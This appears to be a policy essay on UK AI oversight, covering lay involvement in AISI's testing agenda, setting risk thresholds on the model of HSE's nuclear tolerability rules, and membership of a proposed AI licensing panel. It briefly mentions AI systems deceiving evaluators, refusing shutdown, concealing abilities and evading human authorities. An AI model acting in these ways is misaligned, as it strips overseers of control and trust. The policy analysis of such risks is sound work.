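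The study cannot establish that funders followed the adults and ignored the children. It counted grants from January 2020, almost three years before the final workshop, so it measures only how well funding matched the list. The match at the top is also less impressive than it looks. "Effective and kinder treatments" is so broad that most laboratory research on cancer drugs fits it, and 85% of the matching studies had not yet reached patients. Bish and colleagues found that every study matched at least one question. The hospital question was specific enough that funders could miss it.

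An AI institute could do the same with a priority such as "make AI safer". Almost anything it already does would qualify.

### What an AI agenda built this way would look like

Suppose AISI ran such an exercise for its 2028 programme. The steering group might have a dozen voting members. Half would be members of the public with direct experience, such as a fraud victim, the owner of a firm that lost data in a cyber-attack and a carer who asks a chatbot for medical advice. The other half would be people who deal with the consequences at work, such as bank investigators, teachers and hospital IT managers. AISI's evaluators would advise the group but not vote, much as the Alliance excludes people who are only researchers from its surveys. AI companies would not fund the exercise, since the Alliance does not let organisations with a commercial interest fund its partnerships.

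The survey would put one open question: "What would you want someone to find out about advanced AI before people come to rely on it?" This asks for things to investigate, which surveys about worries do not. AISI's staff would then sort the answers, and the steering group would approve every removal. Invented examples show how the sorting could work:

| Submission | What the evaluators would report | What would happen to it |
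|---|---|---|
| Could it copy my daughter's voice and get my bank details? | A test can answer this, and fraud is within the remit | Goes forward to the ranking |
| Can it help someone make a poison? | AISI already tests this, but some results are secret | AISI answers it with a public summary |
| Does it give worse advice to people who write poor English? | A test can answer this, but ministers have excluded bias | Goes forward, marked as a question for ministers |
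| Will it take my job? | No test of a model can settle this alone | The group sends it to the government's economists |
| Would it refuse to be switched off? | Early tests exist, but specialists disagree about what they show | Goes forward, with the disagreement explained |

The third submission is the most important. If AISI's staff could strike out anything beyond the remit, the exercise would only confirm what ministers had already decided. If the question stayed in and ranked highly, whoever had taken over AISI from the technology secretary would have to defend its exclusion from the remit to people who had asked for the test. Ministers could still refuse the test, and might have good reasons.

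Members of the public and professionals would then rank the remaining questions, with each group's rankings counted separately, as in the cancer partnership. Evaluators would explain what each test involves and roughly what it would cost, and about 25 people would then settle the order at a workshop. A mini-public could settle the order instead, and would be less dominated by people who already care about AI.

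Whether the exercise was worth running would depend on what AISI had to do in response. It could publish a reply to each of the top ten within three months, saying that it would run the test, that another body was already doing so, that no reliable test existed yet, or that it had decided against one, and why. It could also set aside 5% of its £66 million a year. That would be £3.3 million, enough for a modest programme, and would leave the rest for the experts' choices.

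People who raise a question should also see the draft test. Staley and colleagues describe a public funder that responded to a priority on incontinence in disabled children by asking for a survey of what the health service did. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families did for themselves, and two of them joined the study that followed. AISI could make a similar mistake if it answered a question about phone fraud by testing how well a model writes emails.

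A lay seat would also help here. The partnerships' lists faded when nobody had the time or duty to pursue them. Two or three lay members of AISI's advisory board could take on that duty, asking each year what had happened to each item. Their views would carry more weight than a lay member's usually do, because they could cite a ranking by several hundred people as well as their own opinion.

### Unfamiliar risks, secrecy and speed

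Patients know their illness, but nobody has lived through an AI system that deceives its evaluators or helps to start an epidemic. An open survey would probably bring in many questions about scams, jobs and children's use of chatbots, and few about the dangers that most worry AISI's directors. This is a serious objection to letting the public set the whole agenda. A medical researcher interviewed by Staley and colleagues had a similar concern, that some basic science questions would never come up in a partnership even though they could be key to progress. None of the charities in that study funded only the research on its priority list.

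Keeping most of the budget for experts' choices deals with much of this. AISI could also borrow from Quebec and let people choose from a list that includes the unfamiliar risks, with a short explanation of each. The public should be able to add to the list, because whoever writes it has a good deal of power and experts overlook things too, as the breathing exercises showed.

If AISI replied that it had no test for a certain kind of attack, it might alert criminals to the gap. The danger seems small for fraud and ordinary hacking, because a criminal can find out whether a released model will help by trying it. AISI already volunteers some gaps, such as the lack of active defenders in its simulated networks. The danger is greater for biological and chemical weapons, where AISI could reply publicly in general terms and give the details to a lay member with security clearance or to a parliamentary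 committee. Replying only "we cannot comment" would defeat the purpose, so someone outside the institute would need to check how often it did so.

The slowness of these exercises may be the hardest objection to answer. The children's cancer partnership took 26 months from its first survey to its final workshop, partly because of the pandemic, and the palliative care exercise took 21. If AISI had begun a 21-month exercise when Kyle renamed it in February 2025, its list would have been ready in November 2026, after the government had abolished Kyle's department and AI models had become able to take over a simulated company network.

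However, broad questions last longer than particular tests. When Hudson and colleagues checked the 83 questions from the palliative care partnership's first list, published in 2015, they found in 2023 that no review had fully answered any of them. That list's top priority, care outside working hours, ranked ninth on the new list. "Can it trick me out of my savings?" will probably remain a good question for years, even if the test that answers it needs rewriting every few months.

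AISI could therefore separate the survey from the ranking. It could run the full survey every two or three years and keep the questions in a standing pool. A smaller group could meet for a day or two every six months to rank them again in light of new results, which is closer to what the Quebec communities did. Between meetings, the directors could add an urgent test at once, then tell the lay members which listed test it had displaced and when that test would be reinstated.

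## Setting risk thresholds: who decides how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold is meant to determine whether an AISI test result is bad enough to act on. It combines a technical estimate with a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept, though it can look purely technical.

### The estimate and the judgement

Setting a risk threshold means judging how likely a harm may be before someone must step in, which is different from estimating how likely the harm is. An engineer might estimate that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. Whether the village below should have to live with that chance depends on things like who gets the water and whether the villagers had a choice, and an engineer's training is no help with those.

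For a frontier model, the risk estimate is usually several guesses multiplied together. In an invented example, ten groups a year try to use the model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. One in 100 of them gets past the developer's safeguards, one in 50 of those builds an attack that works, and one working attack in 1,000 kills at least 1,000 people. Multiplied together, these numbers give a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of an attack that kills that many people.

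AISI could test the safeguards and some of what the model adds to an attacker's skill. Police and intelligence agencies would have to estimate the number of groups, and water engineers the death toll. Errors in the four guesses also multiply, so if each is half what it should be, the true chance is 16 times the estimate, or about 1 in 31,000. Specialists are a long way from agreeing on figures like these, and a lay member can't resolve their disagreement. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are.

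The two parts affect each other. When an estimate runs from 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 500,000, someone has to choose which end to plan for, which is a judgement about caution. The judgement also needs facts, such as what the model is good for and what stronger safeguards would cost. But the parts are separate enough for different people to be responsible for each.

### Developers set both parts themselves

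At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly. Each company could choose its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published by then. They work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

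Overall marks ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check. The marks are low partly because SaferAI set a high standard, taking its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

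In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before the company would hold a model back. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leaders decided what was sufficient, on the advice of an internal group.

xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain figures. One condition for deploying a model was that it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it was supposed to refuse. Anyone with the test could check that, but it is a pass mark for refusals and not a limit on harm. If the one answer in 20 could be a usable recipe for nerve gas, the figure is far too lax. If most of the requests are for things found in textbooks, it may be needlessly strict.

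Stelling and colleagues found that several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. This is partly reasonable, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the acceptable level of risk for all of them.

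Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. The state can therefore hold a company to its risk threshold, but the company still chooses that threshold, and a vague one is harder to break. Developers know their systems best, so it makes sense to ask them to estimate the risk. That knowledge doesn't justify letting them decide how much risk is acceptable, because they gain from a release while other people bear most of the risk.

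### Tolerable risk and its origin in nuclear power

In the 1980s Britain had a similar argument about nuclear power. Officials had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable.

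HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The commission that oversaw HSE invited public comments and published them all. A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People *accept* a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They *tolerate* a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and expect that person to keep reducing it where possible. HSE wrote that final judgements about whether a risk was tolerable were "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who had to bear it, who were entitled to the best possible technical advice.

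In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out the same approach for hazards at work in general. It has three regions:

- *Unacceptable.* The regulator rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. For the risk of death, HSE put the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
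- *Tolerable.* The activity can go ahead if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
- *Broadly acceptable.* The regulator usually asks for nothing more. HSE put this boundary at 1 in a million a year, which it compared to picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar.

HSE described these figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Public concern could also outweigh the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, HSE's parent commission consulted on licensing adventure centres and pointed out that the historic risk of death was low. The public wanted licensing anyway, and it began in 1996.

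For some decisions, one committee estimated the risk and another judged how much was acceptable. When HSE set limits on toxic substances in workplace air, a scientific working group first asked whether there was a level of exposure with minimal risk to health. If the group could not identify one, a separate advisory committee proposed a limit by weighing the risk against the cost and effort of reducing it, and the proposal went to public consultation. Employers' and employees' representatives sat on both committees with the scientists, so the committees differed more in the questions they answered than in who sat on them. AISI could do the scientific group's job for AI, but nobody in Britain has the advisory committee's job of proposing a limit.

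### A worked example: 50 deaths and 1,000 deaths

HSE also set a limit for accidents that kill many people at once, based on the level of risk that ministers had accepted at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where large industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. Under the 2001 version of the limit, an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

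An accident that could kill 1,000 people should presumably have a stricter limit, but the criterion does not specify how much stricter. HSE referred readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other numbers of deaths. One way is to lower the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. Since 1,000 is 20 times 50, the accident must be 20 times less likely, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Another is to lower the limit with the square of the number of deaths, so the accident must be 400 times less likely, or 1 in 2,000,000 a year. For *N* deaths, the annual limit is 1/5,000 × (50/*N*)^*a*, where *a* is 1 for the proportional rule and 2 for the square rule.

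| Deaths in one accident | Limit under the proportional rule | Limit under the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2,000,000 a year |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 billion a year |

The imaginary attack on the water supply had an estimated risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, which is five times below the proportional limit and four times above the square limit. A regulator using the proportional rule would therefore let the developer release the model, while one using the square rule would not, even though they agree about every fact. This example is only illustrative, because HSE intended the criterion only for major industrial installations and nobody has a reliable estimate of this kind for an AI model.

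People disagree about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 20 accidents that each kill 50. Under the proportional rule, the two are equally bad. Under the square rule, which Dutch guidance on hazardous sites has used, each death in the large accident counts 20 times as much as a death in one of the small ones. People who prefer the square rule can argue that a very large accident destroys whole communities and overwhelms hospitals. Others reply that governments would save more lives by spending the money on preventing common small accidents instead of rare large ones. Testing a model can't show which side is right, and people can take part in the argument without knowing any machine learning.

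Testing can still matter a great deal. In 1988 HSE calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in a million a year. After allowing for things it could not calculate, such as some human errors, it gave a range of up to 1 in 100,000. If the estimate for the AI model were too low by the same factor of ten, the true risk would be 1 in 50,000, which fails both rules. An AI estimate is likely to be less reliable than HSE's. HSE noted in 1992 that nobody could exhaustively test a computer program because there were too many possible combinations of inputs, and programs then were far simpler than a frontier model.

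Someone must also decide what counts as a single source of risk. HSE counted one site under one company's control, or one pipeline or railway line. If ten developers each release a model with a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 50,000 a year, yet each developer can still report a risk below the proportional limit. Testing can't settle whether the limit should apply to each model or to the whole industry.

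Probabilities for AI risks may never be good enough for this arithmetic. HSE sometimes worked without them. When it studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into a few streets in north-west London each year, it ranked the dangers on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" and considered the views of residents, the council and the police. An AI threshold could also be a plain description of a dangerous ability, such as enabling someone without training to take over a hospital's network. Someone would still have to choose which hospital and decide whether one success in ten attempts is too many.

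### What the Commons committee recommended

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards for AI. The first was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

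According to the Society for Computers and Law, AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. The MPs had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. They also wanted firms, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, what evidence they are based on and what right there is to challenge them.

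The main strength of this arrangement is that it keeps the judgement away from both the developers and the testers. Canvey Island is a precedent, because there too ministers made the judgement after a debate in Parliament. But the installations at Canvey already existed, so ministers were deciding whether people could go on living beside them, and the level of risk they approved became the basis for a national criterion. The weakness is that ministers might likewise call tolerable whatever risk is posed by the AI models already on the market.

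How much ministers decided would depend on how precisely they wrote their instructions. If they told the regulator to prevent "unacceptable" harm, its staff would have to decide what that meant. Some people would prefer that. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calling for a single AI regulator "to set policy" as well as enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a flexible bill that delegates technical decisions, and lists thresholds among the technical details. The think tank may partly have meant the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Officials could reasonably set those, but how much risk of mass deaths the public should tolerate is not a technical detail.

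AISI could also end up judging how much risk is acceptable without anyone intending it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. If those standards set how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, AISI's staff will have drafted that judgement, and ministers might approve it as a purely technical matter.

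### Should only ministers decide?

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The case for letting ministers alone set the acceptable level of risk is that voters can remove them but not a lay member or a mini-public. A strict limit might also keep a useful medical model out of British hospitals or cause a quarrel with Washington, and ministers, unlike a panel on AI risk, are responsible for such consequences. HSE offered some support for this case in its 1992 text, where it wrote that society could settle whether to run major risks only as it settles other big questions of benefit and cost, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

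The weak point is that voters have little control over this particular decision. *Guardrails for growth* may make ministers answerable to Parliament, but few people choose a government for its position on AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues for mobilising the public on AI, reports that people broadly favour strong regulation but rank the issue low compared with others. A minister who set the limit too high would probably lose no votes until something went wrong. Ministers also want the growth that AI may bring, and the minister who approves a risk may have left office long before any harm occurs.

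Citizens and lay members could take part through public discussion, which HSE put first in its list. They could set the level of acceptable risk themselves, or advise ministers and leave the decision to them. Setting the level would give them real power, but it would take the decision away from the only people voters can dismiss. Advising avoids that problem, but ministers could ignore the advice, or learn what the public wants more cheaply from an opinion poll.

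### What surveys show about the public's tolerance

Most surveys about AI measure how worried people are, which does not show ministers how much risk people would accept. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, a common reason was having other priorities, and 23.4% of responses rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Someone who agreed with the statement might still accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster for the sake of better medicine, or might accept no chance at all.

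An older American survey had more exact wording. As GovAI's *Appendix B* shows, respondents first read that a global risk was an uncertain event that could have a significant negative effect on at least 10% of the world's population. They then gave their views on how likely various global risks were. Estimating likelihood is half of setting a threshold, and the public has no special knowledge of it. The definition doesn't specify how likely such an event may be before a government should act.

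In a 2025 survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. These answers show a clear preference for caution, but the survey's wording makes them hard to turn into a risk threshold. Nobody can prove that any technology is entirely safe, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote in 1992 that there was no such thing as "nil risk". Respondents might have taken "safe" to mean a risk of 1 in a thousand or 1 in a billion.

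Researchers can ask people directly how much risk they will accept. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues did this in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), with 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. For each of 30 activities and technologies, participants could call the present risk acceptable, or say how many times greater it could be or how many times smaller it would have to be. They thought most of the risks were too high. They would accept higher risks from activities they thought more beneficial, which is how HSE expected people to treat a tolerable risk. But the sample was small and unusually engaged in public affairs, and the list did not include AI.

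A version for AI might ask: "A new AI model would help doctors find cancers earlier. Experts think there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that criminals will use it in an attack that kills 1,000 people. Should the company be allowed to release it?" Different groups of respondents would see different probabilities and death tolls, and the researchers could use the answers to work out whether the public's views were closer to the proportional rule or the square rule. I expect the answers would be unreliable. Many people find it hard to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 2,000,000, which is why HSE used its grain of sugar comparison. Describing a different benefit, or writing the same risk as a percentage, might also change the result.

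### Advice on the level from citizens and lay members

A mini-public would have time for explanations that a survey leaves out. Over two or three weekends, forty people could hear from AISI's evaluators and from people who expect to benefit from the models, and then answer a few questions. Is one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 20 that each kill 50? Should the limit be stricter for a risk that people can't avoid? If the experts' range is wide, which end should the government plan for? Ministers would then set the level and publish their reasons, including any for departing from the advice, and they could no longer present the decision as a technical matter.

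Public involvement is slow, which makes it awkward for choosing tests. This is less of a problem for setting risk thresholds, because people's views on large accidents probably change slowly. In 2001, HSE kept the 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 limits it had set out for nuclear power. A government could involve the public again every five years or so, and earlier if a serious incident changed people's minds.

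But a mini-public disbands, and thresholds can change afterwards. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. A government could do the same. If a popular model slightly exceeded a threshold, the government would be under pressure to decide that the threshold had been set too low.

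Two or three standing lay members, either on AISI's advisory board or at the new regulator, could watch for that. They would keep a record of the risk level ministers had set, the reasons given and every later change. When officials proposed a change, the lay members would ask whether new evidence had altered the estimate or whether someone now wanted to accept more risk, and they would publish the answer. Their tendency to defer to experts would matter less here than in most jobs, because they would not be disputing the experts' figures. They would only have to notice, for example, that the limit had risen from 1 in 2,000,000 last spring to 1 in 100,000 now, and ask who decided that and whether it was before or after the test results came in.

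## Licensing decisions: what an AI licensing body would decide and who would vote

Once ministers have set a risk threshold, somebody has to apply it to a particular model and tell the company whether it can release it. Nobody in Britain has that job. Regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or block one they think is too dangerous, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Two parliamentary committees want to create a regulator with these powers, and American politicians and companies have proposed several others. The proposals cover the powers of these bodies in much more detail than their membership.

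Some of the proposed bodies would grant licences, which developers would need before releasing a model. Others would let developers release a model unless officials intervened. This matters for lay members because a licensing panel considers every case and has time to read the papers, while a body with the power to intervene meets only when something is going wrong.

### The British proposals

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and wants ministers to bring in a bill in the next parliamentary session. The proposed regulator would be separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, it could order independent checks of a developer's safety claims, halt risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use. A material change to a high-risk system would trigger a fresh assessment. The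 Society's account leaves unclear whether a developer would need permission for each release or could go ahead unless the regulator objected. Neither that account nor the committee's summary covers who would sit on the regulator, including whether it would have lay members.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers far more than frontier models. The committee's MPs and peers were worried about software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action or recognises faces in the street. They want a single independent statutory body to write codes of practice, hear concerns about AI and punish wrongdoing. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance, which is a licence in the strict sense. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's guide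 to the report, describe a body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry.

The committee's announcement and summary do not mention a board or lay members either. The committee wants a public consultation on which uses of AI the law should ban. In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer also called for public engagement on AI legislation. Both proposals would let people comment while the rules are being written, but not vote on individual cases.

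An official drafting the AI bill would find nothing about lay members in either summary. This does not mean that anyone has rejected lay seats, since details of membership usually go in a bill. The HFEA's lay majority, for example, comes from its Act.

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is more drastic. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced it in September 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), it would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can overpower or evade human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to build such systems. A ban would leave no releases to vote on, but somebody would still have to decide which systems and resources it covers. ControlAI's introduction to the draft, *UK ASI Draft Bill*,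 doesn't identify who would decide, and Mondaq's account doesn't mention a regulator. Bills like this one, which an MP introduces without government backing, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Ministers have not committed to any of this. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. On 23 September, before the business committee published its report, Narayan (2026) wrote to its chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and by convention its reply to the business committee is due in January 2027. On 30 November Burnham set out four safeguards,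 including independent experts who would assess how well companies manage risk. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) does not list a regulator among the measures.

The government has rejected outright a proposal from members of the House of Lords to let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The same objection applies to a British licence.

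### The American proposals

US proposals differ mainly in who would make the final decision. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would license auditors, not models. Transformer reports that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, and that a clause overriding state laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

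Anthropic has written a bill under which private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine developers and their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an evaluator who found a grave danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the AI, and threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the risk must also be imminent.

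The judge isn't a lay member, because presidents appoint judges for their legal ability, but most judges know no more about machine learning than the general public does. A federal judge has life tenure, usually gives written reasons and is subject to appeal. The company's bill would leave the final decision to a non-expert who has heard the evidence, even though its staff know these models as well as anyone. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed independent safety tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

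Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new cabinet-level agency. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until the agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (2026). Theirs is the only one of the American proposals to come with a description of a standing advisory board, which would be reserved for "experts on artificial intelligence", according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

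The AI Kill Switch Act, whose backers include Representative Ted Lieu, would let a politician decide when to slow or shut down a model. The Homeland Security secretary would make the decision after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Lieu's office. Possible triggers include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or an AI trying to conceal its abilities.

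An older model bill for a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration comes closest to the HFEA's wording. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary on the bill, explains that senior staff could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. The HFEA also defines lay members by what they have not done. But the bill's restrictions are meant to prevent favouritism, and a professor of machine learning with no shares could run the agency.

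| Proposal | Who would decide | What they would decide | Members or advisers in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulator separate from AISI | The regulator | Whether to delay or ban a release, or suspend a service | None described |
| UK human rights oversight body | The body, on the lawyers' reading | Whether a high-risk system may go on the market, or must leave it | None described |
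| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Not described | Which systems and precursors the ban covers | None described |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | CAISI | Which auditors may check developers | None described for this job |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Whether to block a release | Private evaluators supply evidence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Whether a model passes review | A board of AI experts |
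| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | Whether to slow or shut down a model | Two other senior officials, whom the secretary consults |

These entries come from sponsors' summaries and press reports, and the full texts may contain more. None of the American bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

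### How Washington decided in mid-2026

The American government has already made release decisions without a licensing body. In mid-2026 it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included David Sacks, the former White House AI czar; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and several business leaders.

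Seven officials took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to Politico reporting cited by Transformer. They included the national cyber director and the official who manages the president's paperwork, but nobody from CAISI. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for demands friendlier to industry.

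The department also had to hold the models back using export law, which Congress had written for another purpose. Lieu called this awkward, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Export law governs which foreigners may receive a product, not whether its risks are acceptable. That helps explain why an order aimed at foreign nationals ended with Anthropic cutting off its American customers too.

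Few of these officials were AI specialists, so the decision already involved non-experts. According to Transformer, the process had no fixed panel, published test or vote. Nobody in the federal government was legally required to listen to CAISI, and a lay member of CAISI would have had no more influence than its director.

Supporters of the administration could reply that these officials work for an elected president, that they moved quickly, and that they relented when the harm became clear. A licensing panel would probably have been slower. But a company can prepare more easily for a panel that applies a published test than for a contest between the Treasury secretary and a former adviser. Other developers could also learn from the panel's reasons how to get a model approved.

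### One release decision, step by step

Suppose Britain has a licensing body in 2029, and an American company applies to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model could help hospitals repair their networks or help criminals break into them. The procedure below is invented, and combines the powers that the two committees want with the way the HFEA works.

The *application* describes what the model can do, which safeguards the company has added and how it wants to release the model, in this case to anyone with an account. The regulator's staff check that the file is complete. They could also approve minor updates themselves, as the HFEA's staff do with most licence renewals. This step needs no lay members, but if staff could decide case by case what counts as minor, an awkward application might never reach the panel. Lay members could help write the rule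 for which cases must go to a vote, for example any model more capable than those already on the market.

AISI then supplies the evidence. With the safeguards switched off, the model takes over a simulated hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. AISI's testers get past the safeguards after nine hours. Using this and advice from the police, specialists put the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people at between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 400,000 a year. The panel does not vote on these figures, but a lay member can still ask a useful question, such as whether safeguards that take nine hours to break protect anybody if the first person to succeed can post the method online.

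Ministers and Parliament set the *criteria*. Suppose the limit for an attack on that scale is 1 in 100,000 a year, which falls inside the specialists' range. If the law allows a licence only when members are "satisfied" that the risk is below the limit, they must decide how much doubt to accept. Ministers could remove that decision by ordering the panel always to use the worst estimate, in which case the model would fail without a vote.

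Under the business committee's approach, the more exactly ministers decide which risks are acceptable, the less a panel has to judge. The HFEA's lay members have a real job because Parliament wrote the word "serious" into the law and left the committee to apply it. For lay votes to matter on an AI panel, the law would need a similar standard, perhaps that a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. If ministers set only a numerical limit, engineers could check it without lay members.

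The panel has seven members: three lay members, two computer specialists, a former hospital manager and an economist. They can approve the release, attach conditions, ask for more tests or refuse. Most of the argument would probably be about conditions. The company might have to give the model to hospitals and software firms 60 days before anyone else, so that they can repair their systems first. That would protect patients, but a small security firm or a university team outside the scheme would have to wait, and knowing how the model works does not settle whether they should.

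Members would also have to consider what a British refusal could achieve. Most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledges. If Americans can already use the model, a criminal abroad could attack a British hospital with it whatever the panel decides. Refusal might then mainly stop the hospital from using the model to defend itself. Refusal would make more sense if the company planned to release the files that run the model, which nobody could recall once released, and would change its plans to keep its British customers.

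On a seven-member body, three lay members voting together would decide the result if the four specialists split evenly, but they could not block a release that all four specialists wanted. Four lay members could outvote all the specialists. Some people would find that alarming, so the law could require at least one specialist to support any approval. A lay majority could then refuse a model that the specialists thought safe enough, but it could not approve one that all of them thought dangerous.

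The regulator publishes its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If the panel rejects AISI's advice, it explains why, as the HFEA's Licence Committee must when it rejects an adviser's recommendation. Lay members could insist on reasons that a hospital manager can follow, and could also publish a dissent.

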